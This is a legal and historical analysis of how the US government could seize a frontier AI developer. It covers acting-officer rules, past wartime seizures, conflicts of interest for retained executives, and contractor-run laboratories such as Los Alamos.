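The disputes over US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in each district, are mostly about the first-assistant rule. The Attorney General can appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose one. Sigal Chattah became interim US attorney for Nevada in April 2025. Just before the 120 days ended, Chattah resigned, became first assistant, and then ran the office as acting US attorney. Sutherland (2026) explains in *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals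 Court Fight* that this kept Nevada's judges from choosing a replacement.

The administration had some support for this. *FAQs on the Vacancies Act*, from GAO, the congressional audit agency that monitors compliance, says that someone who becomes first assistant after a vacancy may generally serve as acting officer. The Act also does not expressly require the first assistant to have held that job when the post fell vacant. But the Act lets only the President depart from the default choice. If a department could appoint a new first assistant at any time, it could put almost anyone in charge, and the limits on the President's choices would have little effect.

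Three appeals courts have sided with the challengers. The Third Circuit ruled in December 2025 that Alina Habba, once Trump's personal lawyer, had served unlawfully in New Jersey, and she resigned, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Asks Full Third Circuit to Allow Habba Appointment* (2026). In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Chattah. Four days later the Second Circuit ruled against the acting US attorney in northern New York, who had subpoenaed the state's attorney general, Letitia James, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed* (2026).

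Neither August ruling has settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is on hold, and Chattah was still in office in late November, according to Sheehan's *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* (2026). The Second Circuit refused to suspend the New York disqualification. The Justice Department has asked the Supreme Court to hear both cases, and the justices were due to consider the requests on December 4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Justices to consider disputes over transgender servicemembers, E. Jean Carroll's jury award* (2026).

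If the Court sided with the government, a President could have a favored person made first assistant at an existing agency and put them in charge of the agency the same day, without a Senate vote on either job. Congress might well place a seized developer inside such an agency. The person in charge could then be a White House aide or the developer's former chief executive.

### Three ways to cover the gap

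The President could order a sitting Cabinet secretary to take control using powers the secretary already has by statute. This avoids the appointment problem, because the Senate has already confirmed the secretary and there is no new office to fill. But those powers do not include licensing AI developers, and might not include seizing the company at all. The secretary would also have a department to run, so subordinates would make most of the decisions.

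Delegation could spread the work, and its legal limits are now before the Supreme Court. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Sauer, Duva and colleagues), the government asks whether someone who cannot serve as the acting officer may still receive all of a vacant office's delegable duties. The Third Circuit had rejected a delegation that in effect made someone the acting officer. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, had been more permissive in 2022, in a later round of the *Arthrex* case. The Patent Office then had no Director, and the Commissioner for Patents, whom the Senate had not confirmed, used the Director's new power to review patent judges' decisions and denied Arthrex's request for review. The court upheld the denial because the Director could have delegated that power.

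Even the permissive rule would not help the Federal AI Corporation much, because no one there would have the power to delegate until its first directors took office. The Patent Office, by contrast, had past Directors and a standing order that delegated their duties to subordinates.

The third method is for the charter to make the holder of an existing office the interim head. The 2010 law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau authorized the treasury secretary to perform its functions until the Senate confirmed a director. For an AI corporation, the energy secretary's existing duties are the closest fit.

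In January 2011, before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had a director, the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve advised that the Treasury secretary could use the powers the bureau took over from older agencies but not some of its new ones, such as supervising lenders that were not banks. Much of the bureau's new work had to wait until President Obama appointed Richard Cordray as director during a Senate break in January 2012. Such appointments are now mostly impossible, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) that a Senate recess of less than ten days is normally too short for them, and the Senate can avoid a longer one by holding brief sessions every few days. The charter of a federal AI corporation should therefore give its interim head all its powers or list the ones that must wait.

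The charter should also exclude the Vacancies Act. When Richard Cordray resigned as director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2017, the bureau's statute made the deputy director its acting head, but President Trump used the Vacancies Act to appoint the White House budget director. The deputy sued, and a trial judge refused to block Trump's choice. A charter that named the energy secretary to run the developer could also put an acting secretary in charge whom nobody had confirmed for that job, because an acting official normally has the full authority of the office. Congress could limit the role to a Senate-confirmed secretary and name a second official as backup.

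An interim clause also needs an end date. A President who was happy with the energy secretary in charge would have little reason to nominate directors. Congress could write the clause so that the interim head would lose the power to release weights or refuse licenses if the President had not nominated a full board within, say, 90 days.

### A seizure on March 1, 2027

The Vacancies Act would never authorize acting directors. To see how its deadlines work, suppose instead that Congress puts a single Senate-confirmed administrator in charge and writes no interim clause. The charter takes effect on Monday, March 1, 2027, and that morning the President names the Senate-confirmed deputy energy secretary as acting administrator.

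| Date | Event | What a challenger could attack |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Acting service begins | Any decision reserved to the administrator, because the office is new |
| September 26 | Day 210, counting March 1 as the first | The same objection only |
| September 28 | Last lawful day, if the Senate next sits on September 27 and 28 | The same objection only |
| September 29 | The office becomes vacant because the President has nominated nobody | Every reserved decision from this date, even if the Act covers new offices |
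| November 1 | The President nominates an outsider and the deputy resumes acting | New decisions only on the new-office ground; those from September 29 to October 31 remain void |
| January 3, 2028 | The Senate returns the nomination, and 210 more days begin | The new-office ground only |
| August 1, 2028 | Time has run out without a second nomination | Every reserved decision from this date |

The period runs two extra days in September because September 26 is a Sunday. If the last day falls when the Senate is not in session, the Act extends the period to the second day the Senate is next in session and receiving nominations. The November entry relies on rulings by several appeals courts that accepted a gap in Nancy Berryhill's service as acting head of the Social Security Administration. She resumed the role in 2018 when the President nominated someone else for the post, about five months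 after her first period had run out.

The decisions at risk include license refusals, the release of weights and any contract that only the administrator may sign. A company refused a license on October 4 would have an especially strong case. A chip contract that the administrator could have delegated to a procurement officer would probably survive in courts that ignore delegable duties, but not in courts that count them.

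The President could also cut short the deputy energy secretary's acting service by nominating the deputy for the permanent job. Under the *SW General* rule, a nomination on June 1 would require the deputy to stop acting that day, nearly four months before the 210 days ran out. The starting date is also open to argument. If the President had signed the charter on February 1 and the office existed from then, a challenger could count from that date and treat August 29, not September 26, as day 210.

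Congress could avoid most of this by creating the offices first and seizing the company only after the Senate had confirmed its leaders. But the delay would give the owners months to move staff, money or copies of the weights abroad. A clause naming a confirmed secretary as interim head would let the government seize the company at once, and the dates in the table would not matter while the clause was in force.

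## Who ran companies the government seized in the past?

If the government seized an AI company, its existing leaders would probably keep their jobs at first. In the short seizures of the 1940s and 1950s, most of which were attempts to stop a strike, a Cabinet secretary took formal control but generally left the managers in place. The owners got their business back when the emergency ended. When the government wanted an industry to work differently, or thought the managers were the problem, it tended to replace them or make them cut their ties to the owners.

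The fullest record of these seizures is a list that Justice Frankfurter attached to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). It covers about 60 seizures in labor disputes between 1941 and 1950, and eight made for other reasons during the Second World War.

### The railroads, 1917–1920

President Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917, when they were failing to carry the traffic of a wartime economy. He acted under a 1916 army appropriations act that let the President seize transport systems in wartime. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*, the secretary of war took possession, and Wilson chose William McAdoo, his treasury secretary and son-in-law, to run the system as Director General of Railroads. In March 1918 Congress authorized the President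 to guarantee the owners compensation.

The railroad presidents kept running their lines for almost five months after the seizure. On May 20, 1918, McAdoo relieved them all of operating duties (*Rail Presidents Removed*, Utah Digital Newspapers) and began appointing a federal manager for each road who answered only to the government. He wanted to choose the managers from each road's own operating officers to avoid disruption, and said that many of the presidents might get the job. *Railroad Administration, U.S*, an encyclopedia entry, confirms that the federal manager was "usually an officer of the corporation".

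Railroad executives still ran the trains, but they now worked for the government. McAdoo required the new managers to give up any position as an officer or director of a railroad company because "no man can serve two masters," as he wrote in *Report to the President* (1918). Officers who chose to stay with their companies could protect the stockholders and creditors but had no say in operations. Seven regional directors, all experienced railway executives, supervised the managers. They earned $40,000 to $50,000 a year, when private railroads had paid as much as $100,000. McAdoo reported that 1,925 officials were doing the work of 2,325, but his figures show another 136 officials in the regional and Washington offices.

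The separation mattered because McAdoo's orders often went against the interests of individual companies. He ended competition for traffic and merged the railroads' city ticket offices. He also favored the more northerly main lines for fast traffic between Chicago and the East, which left the lines around Pittsburgh free for local freight. A railroad president who expected to run his company again would have had good reason to resist sending customers to a rival. Federal control lasted 26 months, until a statute ended it on March 1, 1920.

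### Coal mines and Montgomery Ward

President Roosevelt seized the coal mines in May 1943 without citing any statute. The next month Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, also called the Smith–Connally Act, which let the President take over a plant or mine if a labor dispute threatened the war effort. The government had to keep the existing terms of employment unless the War Labor Board changed them, and return the property within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency.

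Even so, the government made lasting changes at the mines. In 1943 the interior secretary ordered a six-day week to raise miners' take-home pay. After another seizure in May 1946, the secretary himself signed a contract with the United Mine Workers that included a wage increase, mine safety rules and a welfare and retirement fund. That seizure lasted until June 30, 1947. Frankfurter noted that companies generally kept the new terms of employment after they got their property back, so the owners in effect accepted concessions the government had made to the union.

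However, the owners were entitled to payment, even for temporary possession. In the steel case, Justice Douglas cited *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), which arose from the first mine seizure, for this rule and thought it applied to a seizure of a single week. Compensating the owners of a frontier AI developer could be very expensive.

The government seized facilities of Montgomery Ward, a Chicago retailer, three times in 1944 when the company would not give in. It took over the Chicago facilities on April 25, extended the expired union contract and left after two weeks. Twelve days later it seized the company's manufacturing division in Springfield, Illinois. In December it took facilities in Detroit and elsewhere, held them until October 1945 and required workers who had joined the union to remain members. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the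 Home Front* calls the Ward case one of the most newsworthy uses of the Act, though the April order cited no statute.

Montgomery Ward was one of the few companies to challenge the legality of its seizure in court. Its case suggests that determined owners can wait out a short seizure. An AI company that objected to federal safety rules might do the same.

### The railroads under the Army

The government seized the national rail network four more times, each time over a labor dispute and at least partly under the 1916 act. The secretary of war controlled the railroads during the first of these seizures, from December 27, 1943, to January 18, 1944. In 1946 the Director of the Office of Defense Transportation, who was not a Cabinet member, held them for nine days. The third seizure, in 1948, lasted two months.

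The fourth seizure was much longer. On August 25, 1950, two months into the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of the Army to take over the railroads, three days before a national strike was due to begin. In the order (Truman Library, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, 1950), Truman told the secretary to let the companies' managements keep their functions "to the maximum degree possible". Boards and officers kept operating the lines and collecting money in the companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends. The 1946 order had almost the same wording.

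The Army took control of railroads belonging to 194 companies with only 46 officers, one sergeant and eight civilian clerks working full time, according to *When an Army at war must help at home* (Kirkpatrick, 2007). It stayed in the background and stepped in only when service was at risk, as when workers in Chicago and other junctions called in sick together in December 1950. The unions and companies settled in May 1952, after 21 months.

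At least one railroad executive joined the Army to keep his job. John D. Farrington, the head of the Rock Island line, became a colonel and ran a regional office in Chicago that supervised 21 railroads, including his own. A press photograph in Utah Digital Newspapers shows him in uniform with the caption "Same job, different clothes". McAdoo's rule would have required him to leave the company.

Farrington's position was tolerable because the Army was not trying to move business from one railroad to another. Putting one AI company's chief executive in charge of its rivals would raise the same objection as letting the Federal AI Corporation license its competitors.

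### The steel mills in 1952

President Truman's order of April 8, 1952, put Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer in control of most of the country's steel mills. The order cited no particular statute, and the government conceded that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that allowed seizures. The government called the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

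Sawyer appointed the managers by telegram. He told each company president that he was "called upon as a loyal and patriotic citizen" to serve as operating manager for the United States, and asked him to wire back his acceptance. The text is printed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952). Each manager was to fly the flag, keep separate accounts for the period of government control, and otherwise follow existing practice. Sawyer's first order listed the heads of about 70 companies by name. If the recipient of the telegram was not the chief executive, the appointment passed to the person who was.

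The government later told the trial court that the companies had suffered no irreparable harm, partly because their management was "left in control". But a vice-president of Youngstown Sheet and Tube swore that federal agents with no steelmaking experience could now give orders that damaged the plants, and could see trade secrets that might reach competitors. Another officer said that Sawyer was about to impose a wage increase the company had refused. Both men expected the government to treat steel as it had treated coal.

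The operating managers were therefore running the mills, under protest, for a government that their companies were suing. The arrangement could work for the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ended the seizure because both sides wanted to keep the furnaces running and disagreed mainly about wages and union terms.

### When the government brought in new managers

Frankfurter lists eight wartime seizures unconnected with labor disputes. In each of these, by contrast, the government replaced the managers or sent people to run or supervise the business.

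In April 1942, the government seized Brewster Aeronautical, an inefficient maker of Army and Navy aircraft that was behind on its deliveries. It installed a new board and officers and left after a month. The majority shareholders then placed their votes in a trust that supported the new president for two and a half years. The government also installed a new board at Triumph Explosives, which had apparently paid procurement officers $1.4 million in bribes, and prosecutors indicted former officials. The Navy put its own people in charge of York Safe & Lock and had another shipbuilder operate a badly run Los Angeles shipyard.

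One earlier labor seizure was an exception. When the War Department took over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in 1918, a government corporation called the National Operating Company ran the plant and ended discrimination against union members. Leaving Smith & Wesson's managers in place would have made little sense, since the company's own policy was the issue.

| Seizure | Reason | Authority cited | Who ran the business | Length |
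|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | Wartime congestion | 1916 act and war resolutions | Federal managers, usually former company officers | 26 months |
| Smith & Wesson, 1918–1919 | Labor dispute | No specific statute | A government corporation | 4½ months |
| Brewster, 1942 | Poor management, late aircraft | No specific statute | New board and officers | 1 month |
| Los Angeles shipyard, 1943–1945 | High costs, late ships | 1940 draft law | Another shipbuilder | 20 months |
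| Railroads, 1946 | Labor dispute | 1916 act and wartime statutes | Existing managers | 9 days |
| Railroads, 1950–1952 | Threatened strike | 1916 act | Existing managers | 21 months |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Threatened strike | No specific statute | Company presidents as operating managers | 8 weeks |

The seizures in the table don't show what a president could lawfully do now. The Supreme Court held in the steel case that earlier seizures without Congress's approval did not give the President power to make another, so a seizure like Brewster's would need a statute.

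### Could a takeover of AI follow the strike pattern?

Leaving the existing managers in place could work if the government only wanted to keep an AI developer operating. If the owners threatened to shut down a model that hospitals and the armed forces relied on, the commerce secretary could take formal control, tell the chief executive to keep the service running, and return the company once the dispute was over. A few dozen officials might be enough to oversee the company.

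A takeover meant to change how AI is built would be harder to supervise. Suppose the government ordered the developer to halt its next training run and use six months of computing power for safety tests. The chief executive might disagree with the order, might own a large stake in the company, and would expect to answer to its investors again after the seizure. The Army could see whether trains were running, but an official would find it much harder to tell whether a reluctant manager had tested a model thoroughly or just produced a reassuring report.

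The best argument for keeping the existing managers is still that few people can run a frontier developer. The Navy could send its own people into a lock factory because it had bought weapons for generations, but no federal department has comparable experience training frontier models.

McAdoo's method deals with both problems better than the others. The government would recruit managers from inside the company but require them to resign from it and, in a modern version, to sell their shares. The company's board would still represent the owners and negotiate their compensation, but it would have no say over the models. The method's weakness is that the managers could refuse. Railroad officers who turned down federal jobs left behind tracks and locomotives that others could operate, but much of an AI developer's value is in the knowledge of its staff, who could follow a departing chief executive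 to a competitor. Federal pay would also be less attractive to people with large shareholdings than it was to railroad officers.

The government could act more quickly by following the Brewster example, replacing the board, returning the company within weeks and relying on the new directors to keep the changes. It would need the main shareholders' cooperation, as it did in 1942, and would have no direct control after it left. That might be enough if the problem was a reckless board, but it would not suit a government that wanted to make release decisions itself.

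The strike seizures offer little guidance on when a government takeover of an AI developer should end. They usually ended when the parties settled, and McAdoo's ended about 16 months after the fighting did, but concern about dangerous models has no comparable endpoint. A manager's position could therefore last long enough to count as an office, which the government would have to fill lawfully.

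## Can the company's existing executives stay on?

A government that seized an AI developer would probably want to keep its executives, but their old jobs would give them no federal authority. The government would have to appoint them as inferior officers, hire them as employees, leave them in the private company under federal orders, or commission them in the armed forces.

### Officers and employees

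The safest course is to formally appoint any executive who can commit the government to something. The Federal AI Corporation's board could appoint the seized company's finance chief by a recorded vote if the charter gave it that power and the corporation counted as a department. The chief executive could not, because the board would be the department's head. In *Lucia*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had wrongly let its staff, rather than the commissioners, choose the judge. A new chief executive who simply told the old management team to carry on would repeat that mistake.

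If there were only a seizure order and no corporation, a Cabinet secretary would make the appointments and would need a statute authorizing them. An emergency law should grant that power expressly, to avoid the kind of dispute that divided the justices in *Braidwood*.

An executive without significant authority could join as an ordinary employee. Even a finance chief could probably join this way if a director signed the chip orders that the finance chief prepared.

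Citizenship could be an obstacle. Annual spending laws have long barred agencies, including corporations in which the government owns most of the stock, from paying most noncitizens for work in the continental United States. There are exceptions, but Congress would probably need to write a broader one because many leading AI researchers are foreign nationals.

### Private managers under federal orders

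The government could instead leave the executives on the company's payroll and tell them what to do, as the commerce secretary did with the steel company presidents in 1952. An executive who only ran the company's own business would need no federal power. Orders that gave the executive power over other people would be harder to justify, because under the private nondelegation doctrine, private people may help exercise federal power only if a government agency stays in control.

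The leading example of a violation is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), a case about coal producers who set hours and wages for their competitors. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they governed. Congress then passed a law that let boards of coal companies only propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940).

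The Court relied on the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private nonprofit company to estimate the fund's costs, and those estimates help determine how much each carrier pays. In early 2022 the charge was 25.2 percent of a carrier's projected revenue from the services covered.

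Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, found the company "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and can reconsider its actions from scratch. The company must submit its cost estimates at least 60 days before each quarter, so the FCC has time to revise them. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. Kagan answered that the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval, and that it did not matter how readily the FCC gave it.

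On this reasoning, a chief executive who remained a private manager could recommend releasing a model, and a Senate-confirmed official could lawfully approve the release, even if that official nearly always agreed with the chief executive. But the chief executive could not decide which rivals received licenses.

Courts disagree about how closely an agency must supervise a private body that enforces the law. In 2020 Congress put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and racetrack safety rules for thoroughbred racing, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's rulemaking power because the FTC could not question its policy choices. For example, when people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to second-guess the rule. Congress responded by letting the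 FTC change the Authority's rules.

That satisfied the Fifth Circuit on rulemaking but not on enforcement. Duncan (2026) explained for the court in June, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, that the Authority could investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without the FTC's permission. The FTC could review a fine afterward, but by then "the horse was already out of the barn." Some people would also settle before any review.

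The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. The judges thought the Authority did not have the final say over either rules or enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). Oklahoma and others asked the Supreme Court in May to hear their appeal, and the other side had until August 28 to respond, according to the Court's docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026).

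The horse-racing law was modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Duncan thought FINRA's position was different because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, withdraw FINRA's powers and remove its directors for cause. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision, but it did not rule on Alpine's Appointments Clause claim (Sidley, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2024). A trial judge rejected that claim in April 2026, holding that FINRA is private and "subordinate to the SEC" (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

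Congress could avoid most of this dispute by requiring a federal official's approval before a private manager's decision affects outsiders. It should put this requirement in the charter. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC could require advance approval by regulation, but Duncan answered that an agency cannot rewrite the division of powers in a statute. For the release of model weights, only advance approval would be useful.

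An executive of a seized company would also have a weaker claim to private status than a FINRA official. The Fifth Circuit treated the racing Authority's directors as outside the Appointments Clause because the government had neither created the Authority nor appointed them. An operating manager who is chosen by a Cabinet secretary and serves for years would have a much weaker claim to that status than those directors.

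### Conflicts of interest

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch officers and employees, including those of government corporations, to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that they know would affect their finances. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also covers matters that they know would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a company with which they have arranged a future job. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

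Under Section 208, a chip contract, a license refusal and probably a release decision would be particular matters, but a policy that affected the whole economy would not. The section does not cover genuinely private managers, so a government that left executives in the company would have to write conflict-of-interest rules into their orders.

Suppose the government takes temporary control of a publicly traded AI developer and lets the stockholders keep their shares. It appoints a senior executive who owns two million shares, worth $200 million at an assumed price of $100 each. The executive must then advise whether to delay a model for more safety tests. A delay that lowered the share price by 5 percent would cost the executive $10 million. Ethics regulations exempt small holdings in listed companies, but the limit for a matter involving specific parties is $15,000, or 150 of these shares.

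The executive could comply by staying out of every matter that affects the share price, but would then have almost no work to do. Alternatively, the official who made the appointment could grant a written waiver in advance, after full disclosure, on finding that the interest was "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the executive's service. That finding would be hard to justify for a $200 million interest unless it was a small part of the executive's wealth.

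Selling the shares is the cleanest solution. If the Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate of divestiture before the sale, the executive can defer capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. For shares worth about $200 million that cost almost nothing, this would defer about $40 million in tax at the top federal rate of 20 percent.

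Selling the shares might be difficult, however. Insiders at newly listed companies have usually promised not to sell for several months, and someone who knows about unreleased models or the terms of a takeover cannot lawfully trade on that knowledge. The government might have to buy the shares itself at a fixed price. If Congress bought out all the owners, as it might to create the Federal AI Corporation, the executives would no longer own shares in the seized company. They would still have to sell any shares in rivals that the corporation licensed.

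Selling company stock would not remove the conflict of interest if the executive was on leave with a promise of the old job back, because that promise is itself disqualifying. A separate statute bars most federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work, so the company could not supplement the executive's government salary.

The rules are looser for a special government employee, someone the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Elon Musk held this status in 2025. The company may keep paying the person, but Section 208 still applies and the tax deferral is not available. If the person serves on a federal advisory committee, an official can grant a waiver by certifying that the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The status therefore suits a founder who advises during the handover much better than an executive who stays in charge.

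Section 208 is a statute, so Congress could exempt the retained executives from it altogether. This would make them easier to recruit, but they would then help decide on releases from which they stood to gain. Enforcement already depends on officials who answer to the President, because the Justice Department is responsible for it and competitors cannot sue under Section 208.

### Military commissions

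The Army has been commissioning technology executives since June 2025, when it created a reserve unit called Detachment 201. The Army described the recruits as part-time senior advisers (U.S. Army, *Army Launches Detachment 201*, 2025). The first four came from Palantir, OpenAI and Meta and became lieutenant colonels (DefenseScoop, *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Three more joined in June 2026, including Cloudflare's chief technology officer, and the Navy plans a similar program (Task & Purpose, *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*, 2026).

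The unit is a weak precedent for having officers run a company, because its members advise the Army and their commissions do not put them in charge of a federal enterprise. The President can also appoint reserve officers up to lieutenant colonel without a Senate vote. In *Weiss*, the officers who became military judges without a second appointment had Senate-confirmed commissions and were doing military work. Neither would be true of a reserve officer who was appointed without a Senate vote and ran a corporation that sold models to hospitals, so that officer would probably need a separate civilian appointment.

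A military commission also doesn't remove an executive's conflicts of interest. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* reports that the executives' companies hold billions of dollars in defense contracts. The first four executives commissioned did not intend to recuse themselves from business dealings with the Defense Department, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). Section 208 covers reserve officers while they are on duty, so an executive on long-term active service would face much the same choice about their shares as a civilian.

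Commissioning an executive as a military officer would give the government one advantage, because an officer on active duty cannot simply quit and must obey lawful orders. But the executive would first have to accept the commission. In 1943 the Army planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but dropped the idea after some of the physicists it was recruiting objected.

### Keeping people who can leave

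Lawful status is of little use if the executives or the people under them resign. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that a handful of researchers can make the difference between a leading developer and a mediocre one, and that much of what they know is not written down. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so they can move freely to a rival. Many are already worth tens of millions of dollars or more, which makes them hard to retain with money.

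In the essay's thought experiment, the government forces a developer to remove the safety restrictions from a model. The staff do it, but take twice as long as usual. Over the following month three or four senior people leave, probably starting with alignment researchers, and their teams have to reorganize. By the end, the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier. No American developer has gone through this. The essay's best evidence is that Meta hired leading researchers with enormous pay packages and still had not caught up. This suggests that a team's value does not simply move with its members, which should worry a government planning to rebuild a team after a walkout.

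The strength of staff objections would probably depend on the purpose of the takeover. Researchers who would leave over a weapons order might stay for a safety-testing program. Required share sales may matter less to people who are already rich than to those whose wealth is mostly on paper. If the government seized one developer, staff could join its competitors the next day. If the corporation used its licensing power to close those competitors' frontier projects, staff would have fewer places to go, but some might move abroad or stop working on AI.

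The government could reduce the loss of staff and expertise by announcing early who would keep their jobs, paying retention bonuses itself, and having key employees document their methods before the handover. Congress would have to exempt the corporation from ordinary federal pay limits, as it has for other government corporations.

### Conditions for staying

The seized company's finance chief would need the most formal process to stay on. The charter should authorize the board to appoint a finance chief but should not say who, because naming the person would be an appointment by Congress. After the board's vote, the finance chief would resign from the old company, give up any promise of a job there, and take the oath to support the Constitution, which Article VI requires of executive officers. Until the finance chief had done all this, the corporation's interim head should sign the contracts.

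The board should also put the limits of the job in writing. It might let the finance chief sign contracts of up to $50 million alone, require a director's signature above that, and keep the power to review any contract. The finance chief would sell any shares in AI developers and chip suppliers, and stay out of matters affecting those companies until the sale was complete.

A head of research could stay as an employee under a shorter document stating that they recommend which models to train and release and that others decide. They would still have to sell their shares, because Section 208 covers recommendations. Supervisors would need to check that others actually made the decisions, especially if staff were used to treating the head of research's word as final.

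If the third executive were a founder who refused to sell, the corporation should not give the founder a management job. The founder could join a formal advisory committee under a waiver and answer technical questions, or stay with the old company and negotiate the owners' compensation.

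## Would a contractor-run laboratory avoid these rules?

The government could keep a developer's executives and researchers out of federal office by owning the laboratory and paying a private organization to run it. The Energy Department does this at 16 of its 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs. At an AI laboratory run this way, most of the people who build models would fall outside the Appointments Clause, but federal officials would still have to decide what happens to the models.

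### How Los Alamos works

The government owns the Los Alamos National Laboratory site in New Mexico, and a private company, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The nonprofit research organization Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California own Triad in equal shares, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2022). In 2022 the laboratory had more than 15,000 employees and an annual budget of $4 billion (Texas A&M University, *Feds Extend Management Contract For Los Alamos National Lab*, 2022). The staff work for Triad and, under its contract (NNSA, *Solicitation, Offer and Award*), are not government employees.

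NNSA invited bids in October 2017 and received four that met its requirements, according to Exchange Monitor's trade newsletter, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 27*. It chose Triad on June 8, 2018, and Triad took over on November 1, after a transition for which it received $12.4 million. The contract ran for five years, with five one-year options that NNSA could exercise without Triad's agreement. NNSA exercised all five at once in December 2022 (NNSA, 2022). The contract now runs until October 31, 2028, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026).

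Triad National Security's contract to run Los Alamos was worth up to $25 billion over ten years when Triad won it (GovCon Wire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* (2022)). By the end of January 2026, the government had committed $32.1 billion to it.

Some operators stay much longer. Stanford University has run the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962. In July 2026 the Energy Department signed a new five-year contract with the University of Chicago's company to manage Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago (Bennet 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*).

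Triad chooses the laboratory director, Thomas Mason, who is also Triad's president. The US President does not nominate the director and the Senate does not vote on the appointment, but NNSA has strong influence. If Triad replaces a senior manager within their first three years without written approval, it generally forfeits three years of government reimbursement for the post's salary and bonuses.

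Under the department's standard clause, *Contractor's organization* (2000), the government can also make a contractor take off the work any employee the government considers incompetent, careless, insubordinate or "inimical to the Department's mission". It can remove the contractor's most senior manager for serious failures in performance. The energy secretary must approve a removal. Los Alamos uses a modified version of the clause.

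### Fees, reviews and stop-work orders

NNSA reimburses Triad's costs and pays it a fee. Part of the fee is fixed, and the rest depends on a yearly review. If NNSA and Triad cannot agree on how to measure performance, NNSA decides, and one of its officials alone sets the amount. Triad earned $33.1 million of a possible $40.8 million in its first year and $47.2 million of a possible $49.7 million in its sixth.

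These sums are small for a laboratory that spends more than $4 billion a year, but they may be enough to influence two universities and a nonprofit that also value their reputations. Losing $10 million would hardly matter to an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so its contract would need larger penalties or a real threat of replacement.

NNSA's contracting officer, who administers the contract, can also stop any or all of the work for 90 days at any time, and can give parts of it to another contractor or to federal staff. Any federal or contractor employee may stop work that poses an imminent danger to life. An AI contract could give every engineer the same right to stop a training run.

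### Why the director is not usually an officer

Mason would probably not be an officer of the United States. Congress did not create Mason's position as director, which exists because a private company needs someone to run its contract. The director also cannot sign for the government or change the contract, which only NNSA's contracting officer can do.

In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court took a similar view of three companies working at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory. It held that they had to pay state taxes because they were not part of the government, although they spent federal money on federal work. The case did not concern appointments, and a court could see an AI contractor differently. If the government created the operating company and kept the power to name most of its board, the company would resemble Amtrak, and its leaders might be officers.

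Federal purchasing rules add a separate limit. Under FAR's *Inherently Governmental Functions*, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies may not use contractors for work that only the government should do. The regulation's examples include:

- commanding military forces
- deciding agency policy, including the content of regulations
- conducting foreign relations
- directing intelligence operations
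- approving federal licenses
- deciding which government property to dispose of, and on what terms
- awarding and ending federal contracts

The Los Alamos contract repeats the ban. Contractors may still advise on most of these subjects. They can also carry out inspections and help officials draft regulations, but under the purchasing rules such help can come close to a banned function if it leaves officials with little real discretion. The rewritten version of those rules, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the ban and nearly the same list.

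Even if an agency amended these rules, the private nondelegation doctrine would still apply.

### Dividing the work at an AI laboratory

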